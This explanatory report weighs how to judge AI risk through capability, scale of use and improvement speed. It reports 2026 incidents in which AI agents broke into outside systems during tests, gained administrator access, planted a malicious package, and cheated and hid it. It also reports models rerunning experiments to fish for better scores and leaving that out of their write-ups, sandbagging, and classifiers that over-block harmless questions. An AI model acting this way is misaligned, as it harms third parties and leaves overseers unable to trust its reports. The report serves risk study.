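# Judging the risk of current AI systems by capability, scale of use or speed of improvement

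## What it means to judge an AI system's risk

People tend to judge how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system is by what it can do, how many people use it, or how fast systems of its kind are improving. These measures can rank systems differently. Suppose one company has built a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, but lets only a few dozen security engineers use it. Another company runs a less capable chatbot that writes passable letters and occasionally gives bad medical advice, and millions of people use it every day. The first system looks riskier if we judge by capability, and the second if we judge by scale of use.

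### Expected harm

Most definitions of risk combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. European lawmakers wrote such a definition into the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject: in *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, risk means the probability of harm taken together with its severity. For a system that people use over and over, the idea turns into a working formula:

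**expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × severity**

The failure rate is the share of uses that end in a specified harmful result, and severity is how much harm one such failure does. "Failure" here means failure from society's point of view, so a use counts if a model writes a convincing scam email for a fraudster, even though the software did exactly what he asked. If a system can fail in several ways, one calculates the product for each and adds the results.

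Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, one in 100,000 ends in harm, and the average harm costs $500. That makes 100 failures and $50,000 of harm a day. Suppose also that the engineers use the restricted model 1,000 times a day, one use in 10 million goes badly wrong, and each accident costs $500 million. The expected harm is again $50,000 a day, so by this measure the two systems are equally risky. But the chatbot company sees 100 failures a day and can start working on them. The other company should expect to wait about 27 years for its first accident, and has a 96% chance of getting through any given year without one, so it would learn almost nothing from a clean record.

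The formula also needs a baseline, which is what would have happened without the system. If 60 of the 100 users the chatbot harms each day would have found equally bad advice on a web forum, the chatbot adds only 40 harms a day. If it also talks 70 other people a day out of something equally dangerous, it does more good than harm. Nidhi Kalra, one of five researchers on a panel at the policy institute RAND, made a similar point when she called AI "gas on the fire". She was more worried about climate change, the threat of nuclear war and inequality, which were there already.

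Deployment scale (how many people and organisations use a system, how often, and with what powers to act) mainly determines the number of uses. The powers to act also affect severity, since a model that can only write text does less damage per mistake than the same model with access to a bank account. Capability mainly affects severity, because a system cannot do damage it isn't capable of. It can also lower or raise the failure rate, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but may succeed at harmful tasks that a weaker one would fail.

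Speed of improvement, the rise in capability per unit of time, determines how quickly the terms in the formula change but is not itself one of them. It therefore affects how soon an estimate goes out of date. For small changes, the terms' growth rates add, so if use grows by 2% a month and severity by 1%, the failure rate has to fall by about 3% a month to keep expected harm level.

### Where the formula misleads

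An average is a sensible guide when losses are many, small and recoverable, but a poor one when a single loss could end everything, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Benjamin Boudreaux, another of the RAND panellists, defined an existential risk as an unrecoverable harm to humanity's potential, including futures in which people survive but no longer do anything meaningful. Two of the five panellists said AI poses such a risk, two said it does not, and the fifth, the nuclear strategist Edward Geist, was not sure. He pointed out that even the hydrogen bomb is hard to classify, since today's arsenals probably could not kill everyone.

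The probability is also hard to estimate, because there are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to calculate a rate. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages in circulation guesswork. An error in the guess carries through to the expected deaths. With eight billion lives at stake, a 10% chance of extinction gives 800 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance gives 800,000, and records of everyday failures can't show which figure is closer.

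Assessments miss other harms because no single use causes them. Boudreaux worried most about small harms that worsen over time, such as people trusting one another less and institutions losing their standing. He compared these harms to climate change. An auditor could review every conversation with a chatbot, mark each one harmless, and still miss them. Jonathan Welburn, on the same panel, feared that the owners of the new technology would end up with both the wealth and the decision-making power, which no single use would cause either.

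Some of the harm from an AI system happens before anyone uses it. In The Boston Globe in July 2023, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini counted among the harms of AI systems the environmental damage from training them and the use of creative people's work as training data without their consent. They also stressed that the harms fall unequally, and often on groups that are already worse off, a pattern that a total across all users hides.

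European lawmakers partly accounted for these wider harms with the term "systemic risk". It covers risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, where those models significantly affect the EU market because of their "reach", or where damage to health, safety, rights or society can spread at scale. The European Commission's definition therefore includes both capability and scale of use.

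### Terms

**Capability** is what a system can do when someone sets it up well and it tries, as measured by tests. **Propensity** is how often a system does a harmful thing that it is able to do. An honest locksmith, for example, is able to open every door in the street but has a low propensity to do so uninvited. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, relies on this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) when he discusses a July 2026 break-in by a group of OpenAI's AI agents. He concedes that the damage was minimal, but argues that a group with the same misalignment (roughly, the same tendency to pursue aims that nobody gave it) and greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe.

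A **narrow system**, such as a face-recognition program, performs well on a limited range of tasks and poorly outside it. General-purpose models handle a wide range of tasks, though not evenly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, calls their abilities "jagged" because in early 2026 leading systems answered expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. This unevenness doesn't make a system narrow, and its failures at easy tasks are weak evidence of how it will do at hard ones.

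A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. Last year's frontier model may therefore be ordinary now. Legislators who need a fixed threshold often use a proxy for capability. California's law uses computing power and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

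**Present harm** is harm that AI systems now in use are already causing or contributing to. **Catastrophic risk** is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or comparable damage, but people set very different thresholds for it. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Others use the term for human extinction, which would kill over a hundred million times as many people. Two people can therefore agree that AI poses a "catastrophic risk" while having very different amounts of harm in mind.

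### Two arguments about what to worry about

One line of reasoning starts from change. It will be called the growth argument here:

1. The capabilities of AI systems are rising quickly.
2. More people and organisations are using them, for more purposes and with more powers to act.
3. The harm that these systems could do rises with both.
4. Safeguards and laws take time to design and more time to take effect.
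5. So the way systems perform today is a poor guide to the danger that people should be preparing for.

Someone who holds this view can grant that present systems are narrow or clumsy and still argue that a law drafted this year will have to deal with the systems of several years from now. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because capabilities advance rapidly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. On the second premise, Bengio and colleagues say at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026.

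The present-harm argument starts from people whom AI has already hurt:

1. AI systems now in use are harming people.
2. Simple systems cause many of these harms, so the harms do not depend on further progress.
3. Forecasts about much more capable systems are uncertain.
4. Public attention, regulators' time and money are limited, and what goes to one problem is not available for another.
5. So present harms should come first.

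The second premise is easy to overlook. Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta spent nearly a week in jail after a face-recognition system wrongly matched him to a purse thief in a state he had never visited. The system was neither a chatbot nor a frontier model. The Boston Globe illustrated Harding and Kirk-Giannini's article with his case. Critics writing in Scientific American also cite discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and management software that deprives workers of wages they are owed.

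A person could accept the whole growth argument and the first three premises of the present-harm argument without contradiction. The disagreement starts with the fourth premise, that the two concerns compete. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this premise. They think both kinds of harm come from companies with an incentive to put their own interests ahead of everyone else's, and they would study present and future systems as one field.

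### How the dispute became public

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the growth argument to a wide audience. It was released on 28 March and eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. They wrote that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" and that confidence in a system's safety should increase with the size of its potential effects.

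The proposed pause was aimed at capability and speed of improvement, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that it was not meant to stop anyone using systems already on the market. Amodei, who also worried about future systems, later wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the problem. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

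The first work the letter cited as evidence was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Its authors criticised the letter in a reply published on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded after leaving Google. DAIR (2023) accepted some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that the signatories had addressed none of the harms already under way. It listed these as the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

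The authors also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", arguing that it encourages people to trust a program's output and forget that its builders are answerable for it. They asked for laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models. They also wanted a say for those most affected, including immigrants, artists and gig workers. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

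Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that "immediate AI risks" such as misinformation should be addressed at the same time as later risks, and that it was not too early to build institutions for the later ones.

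In *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, Nature's editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which suits technology companies, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, themselves fellows at the Center for AI Safety, were also concerned. They criticised Hinton for saying on CNN that Gebru's worries were less "existentially serious" than the prospect of machines taking over.

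The argument resumed in September 2026, after several companies' models had broken into outside computer systems over the summer. A young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton found that figure "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such predictions as "complete nonsense", Financial Express reported. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that within days of the resignation, Amodei called for slower capability gains, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

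The replies were familiar too. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that the executives had begun to talk of extinction just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was spreading across party lines. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's own company was winning. Gebru still argued that talk of future autonomous machines draws attention away from discrimination by algorithms and the power of a few companies, in a CNN interview that Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reported around the start of December.

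## What a system's capabilities say about its risk

A model with no capability in biology cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and AI developers have based a procedure on this idea. They name a harm, list the skills needed to cause it, test whether a model has those skills or can provide them to a person, compare the results with a threshold set in advance, and choose safeguards to match. This requires no data about users, so a company can do it before releasing the model.

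### From a named harm to a safeguard

Biological weapons suit the procedure because one successful attack could kill a great many people, and attempts have been too rare for anyone to calculate a failure rate. Anthropic sets one threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types and a higher one for novel weapons. Copying a known weapon requires existing specialist knowledge and the practical skill to apply it, while designing a new one also requires original research.

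An attacker needs all of these skills, so a model's average skill can be a misleading measure of its risk. Suppose a project has five steps, and a person with a model's help has a 90% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 59%. If the model is useless at one step and the chance there is only 10%, the total drops below 7%, although the average over the five steps is still 74%. An assessor who looked only at the average would miss the step that makes success unlikely. But an attacker who finds a skilled accomplice for that step can bring the total back to 59%.

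Assessors test the steps with written questions, planning exercises and, more rarely, trials in which people attempt laboratory work with and without a model. They use the trials to estimate "uplift", or how much more often people succeed with the model than without it.

A lot then depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold for novel weapons. The old version covered models that significantly help attackers, while the new one covers only those that in effect replace scarce human experts, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). A model that halved the time an expert needed might meet the old threshold but not the new one, even with the same test scores.

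In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold in its system card, the document of test results that accompanies a new model. In November, the company judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

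For models at the lower threshold, Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous help. Amodei defended them in a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* prints in full. Amodei admitted that the classifiers also block many harmless questions, and that as a result biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser filters.

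An internal setting also switched off the classifiers' blocking and logging from May 2025 to April 2026 on platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations passed through those platforms. When Anthropic found the gap, it had a Claude model search the conversations. The search found 1,197 suspicious ones, most of them from the company's own teams, and no clear malicious use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of weapon, though not beyond "low". The rating changed because of what Anthropic had learned about its safeguards, even though the models were no more capable than before.

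### The trial with 153 novices

The models of 2025 looked alarming on written tests, where they outscored experts on questions about biological knowledge and laboratory problems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models helped novices do laboratory work. They randomly split 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

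The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that causes no known disease and that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants the methods. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

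Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, as did five of the 76 people without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Even that gap fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers counted everyone who had enrolled. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62.

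The trial is evidence against a very large uplift, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated afterwards that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A model can score well on a test and still be of little help to a real person, for several reasons. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Some laboratory skill is also hard to put into words, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Heavier users of the models were no more successful at growing cells than lighter users, which suggests that more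 time with a chatbot did not make up for missing background knowledge.

The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. An attacker would have to buy materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate steps into one project, none of which participants had to do. But an attacker might also start with more training, take longer than eight weeks or use a better model. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available partway through the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, and by December 2026 both were more than a year old. In his reply, Amodei mentions "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and attempts at misuse that Anthropic had blocked. The trial is good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence about a trained biologist using a model from late 2026.

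### Claude Mythos Preview

Tests of hacking ability are easier to interpret, because a simulated computer network resembles a real one far more closely than a written exam resembles laboratory work. The best-known case of a company treating a model as dangerous before the public could use it also comes from these tests. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes how the company let a small group of organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. According to Amodei, Anthropic had models of this class in February and made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

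Some observers suspected that the claims about Mythos's cyber capabilities were marketing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes two skills that the publicity had conflated. An attacker has to find a flaw in a piece of software and then build an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to break in or do damage.

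Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index for exploits and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the earlier scepticism came from people mistakenly comparing GPT-5.5 with an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was only about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had relied on tests that were too easy for both models to reveal much difference.

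The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious.

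The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as an improvement on earlier models, especially in simulated attacks that require many steps. The released version took over one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute's researchers still could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

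At most a few dozen organisations were using Mythos Preview at the start, yet recorded flaws more than tripled at a group of major software makers, even if extra spending explains part of the rise. These users were repairing the flaws, but an equally small number of attackers could have exploited them. Still, Anthropic withheld the model because it feared what many people would do with it, so the episode is evidence only of potential harm from a capable model with few users.

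### Break-ins during tests

Over the following months, models did break into real systems, before or outside any public use. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that can act on a computer as well as write text) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that OpenAI found the models had become fixated on solving a cybersecurity test and had tried to get information about it. They also disobeyed instructions and covered up their cheating.

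Anthropic then searched its own records, about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, and on 30 July disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that one outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but the partner's setup had connected them to the open internet by mistake. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious.

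Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The damage the companies disclosed was limited. Amodei called the damage in the Hugging Face case minimal. Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху*, citing Anthropic's warnings to investors, reports that one Claude model obtained administrator access to a system, changed its settings and read a user's personal information. Claude Mythos 5 also put a malicious package in a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it.

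Anthropic first told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later withdrew that statement. In September it judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had carried on recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases.

Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, although the rate may have been higher among tests with a working connection. A company could run thousands of tests and never see such a case. The tests were also risky themselves, because developers usually switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic later suspended many tests that give models internet access.

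### Why METR thought the risk was low

If models sometimes behave this way, a low estimate of catastrophic risk needs an explanation. Anthropic argues in its August report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that even if such misalignment had gone unnoticed, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm.

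METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

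If a model's risk is low mainly because its capabilities are limited, nobody needs to know exactly how often it misbehaves, at least for now. Suppose it misbehaves in somewhere between one task in a million and one in 1,000, and the worst result costs $10 to fix. Over a million tasks, the expected loss is between $10 and $10,000, which a large company would hardly notice. If a more capable model misbehaves at the same unknown rate but each failure costs $10 million, the expected loss is between $10 million and $10 billion, and uncertainty about the rate becomes the most important thing about the model.

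The reassurance therefore applies only to particular models and no longer holds once better ones arrive. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the risk that AI takes over the work of AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

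Judging risk by capability also depends on measuring capability correctly, which is getting harder. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated: models now score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Cheating can also make measurements unreliable. When METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time), it got about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR considered none of its figures a robust measurement.

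A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score would then be evidence of limited capability only if the assessor had some other reason to think the model was trying. The argument from limited capability would therefore depend on the model's propensities, which it was meant to leave out. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may notice tests more often than its researchers can detect.

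Better behaviour may not offset the added risk of greater capability either. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also the one whose alignment failures would be the most dangerous. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that people give a more capable model harder and more important work and supervise it less closely, so its mistakes, though rarer, can do more harm.

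### Narrow or uneven

By the end of 2026, calling AI systems narrow understated what they could do, though people who worry about rapid progress sometimes concede the point and critics of the growth argument readily accept it. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers had expected a different answer, as Andreas Maier recounted in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Ten days later, GeekRadar reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space.

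A system can excel at one subject without being general. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years and can do nothing else. Better evidence that Claude and GPT models are not narrow is the range of their tasks already covered in this report: answering expert questions in biology, building exploits, writing software, and designing and running machine learning experiments.

The experiments went badly, however. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October report on work at Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The goal was to match a recent human-invented technique, unknown to both models, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

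On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. Its method also slowed training considerably. After Owen and Bye corrected for this and excluded gains from chance, the figure was 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own.

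The human technique was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They did better but still did not match it, so a lack of ideas cannot fully explain the gap. But this was a single task, and Owen and Bye think recent models score far higher on it than models from a year earlier would have.

Systems that settle famous problems in mathematics may fail at open-ended AI research partly because research results are harder to check. A proof is either right or wrong, and software can check much of it line by line, so a model can try repeatedly and detect when it has succeeded. A training experiment is slow and expensive, and a lucky result looks just like a good one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that research benchmarks mostly cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents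 conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents took on two unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

If that explanation is right, models could become dangerous in computer security well before they are much use to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Someone breaking into a computer, like someone proving a theorem, finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked. Growing cells is more like the training experiment, because it takes days and a culture might die for many reasons. The evidence from 2026 fits this prediction.

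"Uneven" describes such systems better than "narrow" because it doesn't imply where the weak spots are. If a system is narrow, an assessor knows which harms to ignore, since a face-recognition program will not design a virus. An uneven system has to be tested for each harm separately, because neither success in mathematics nor failure at inventing training methods shows what it can do in a laboratory. Weak spots still offer some protection when a harm requires several skills, but a human accomplice or the next model can supply a missing skill.

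### Ability, access and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the focus on capability is misplaced. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change the world around it. They argue that capability does not automatically bring power, because people decide what a system may control and can withhold access to bank accounts, laboratories and weapons however capable it becomes.

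Narayanan and Kapoor had made a related argument about misuse in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). Whether a persuasive email is marketing or fraud depends on circumstances that the model writing it has no information about, and testing the model won't reveal them either. They would therefore put much of the defence elsewhere, for example in email filters.

The incidents of 2026 partly support them. The four Claude break-ins depended on an internet connection that should not have been there, and removing it would have prevented all four with little downside. A system can also be dangerous without intentions of its own. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* dismisses most talk of AI catastrophe and finds little sign that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. It still takes the risk seriously, because criminals and governments can do terrible damage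 with capable software that has no will at all.

But the argument assumes that people know what access they have given. Nobody at Anthropic decided to connect those models to the internet, and the company took months to discover the connection. Through that connection, one model broke into a stranger's system and gained administrator rights that nobody had given it. A sufficiently capable hacker can turn a little access into a lot, so a company can't control access and ability independently. The same faulty connection would have mattered much less a few years earlier, when the models could not have broken into anything.

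## How wide use multiplies failures

A failure too rare for testers to notice can happen every day once enough people use a system. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A developer who tries 1,000 queries before release has about a 0.1% chance of seeing such an answer. If the public then sends a billion queries, the developer should expect 1,000 dangerous answers.

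| Queries | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 1,000 |

### What a clean test can rule out

Developers have to infer the failure rate from tests. According to the statistical rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because a system with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a thousand tests without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion queries. The developer would need about three million tests without a failure to lower this limit to one in a million, and would have to start again with the next version of the model.

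Queries also differ in how risky they are. A request for a cake recipe will almost never produce a dangerous answer, while a cleverly worded question about poisons might do so quite often. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the failure, and the answers are independent of one another, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

**1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)**

Here 1 − pᵢ is the chance that query i goes well. Multiplying these terms together gives the chance that every query goes well, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one does not.

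Very different sets of queries can produce a similar overall chance of failure. If 10,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If 9,999 of them are safe and the last one fails half the time, the chance is 50%. A tester who tried 100 of the queries at random would probably see no failures in either case. In the second case, though, a developer who knew which query was unsafe could remove nearly all the risk by blocking it.

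### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was acceptable, so it can't distinguish a model that was never going to fail from one that nearly did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to get more information from each query. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce nine refusals and then dangerous instructions. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its "elicitation probability". A query's elicitation probability can be one in 100,000 even if every answer the tester has seen was harmless.

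The more queries people send, the worse the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues therefore tried to predict the highest elicitation probability in a large set of queries from a much smaller set. They began by measuring the elicitation probability p of every query in the small set and converting it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p does. They then took the ten highest scores and plotted them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If these points lie close to a straight line, then

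**log(1/n) = aψ + b**

where a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the ten points, and ψ is the score that only one query in n reaches. To forecast the worst query in 90,000, they set n to 90,000, solve for ψ and convert the answer back to a probability.

To see how quickly the risk can grow, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. In a straight-line extrapolation, it shrinks by another sixth with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 4.17 and then 3.47. The worst query in 10,000 should then produce the behaviour about once in 15,000 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 3,000.

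The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The theory shows that the largest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and named their procedure the Gumbel-tail method.

The researchers tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that developers had tuned to comply with any request wrote 100,000 queries for each question. In most experiments, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would respond with one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the "base" versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They compared their forecasts with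 a simpler baseline, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses it to estimate the extremes. Most queries are unremarkable, so the middle of the distribution largely determines that curve.

When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was still about 50-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The log-normal method's average error was about 250-fold.

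The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate makes a developer feel safe when they shouldn't. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method was biased towards caution. But it needs enough test queries. With 100 queries to predict the worst of 10,000, it did slightly worse than the baseline. With 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, its average error was about 16-fold, against more than 300-fold for the baseline.

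Jones and colleagues also used the product formula above to forecast the chance of getting the dangerous sentence at least once. This chance could be high even when no single query worked often, so an attacker who keeps trying may succeed without finding a reliable trick. In another experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how likely it was to pick the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A model's choice between two options may differ from what it does in a real task.

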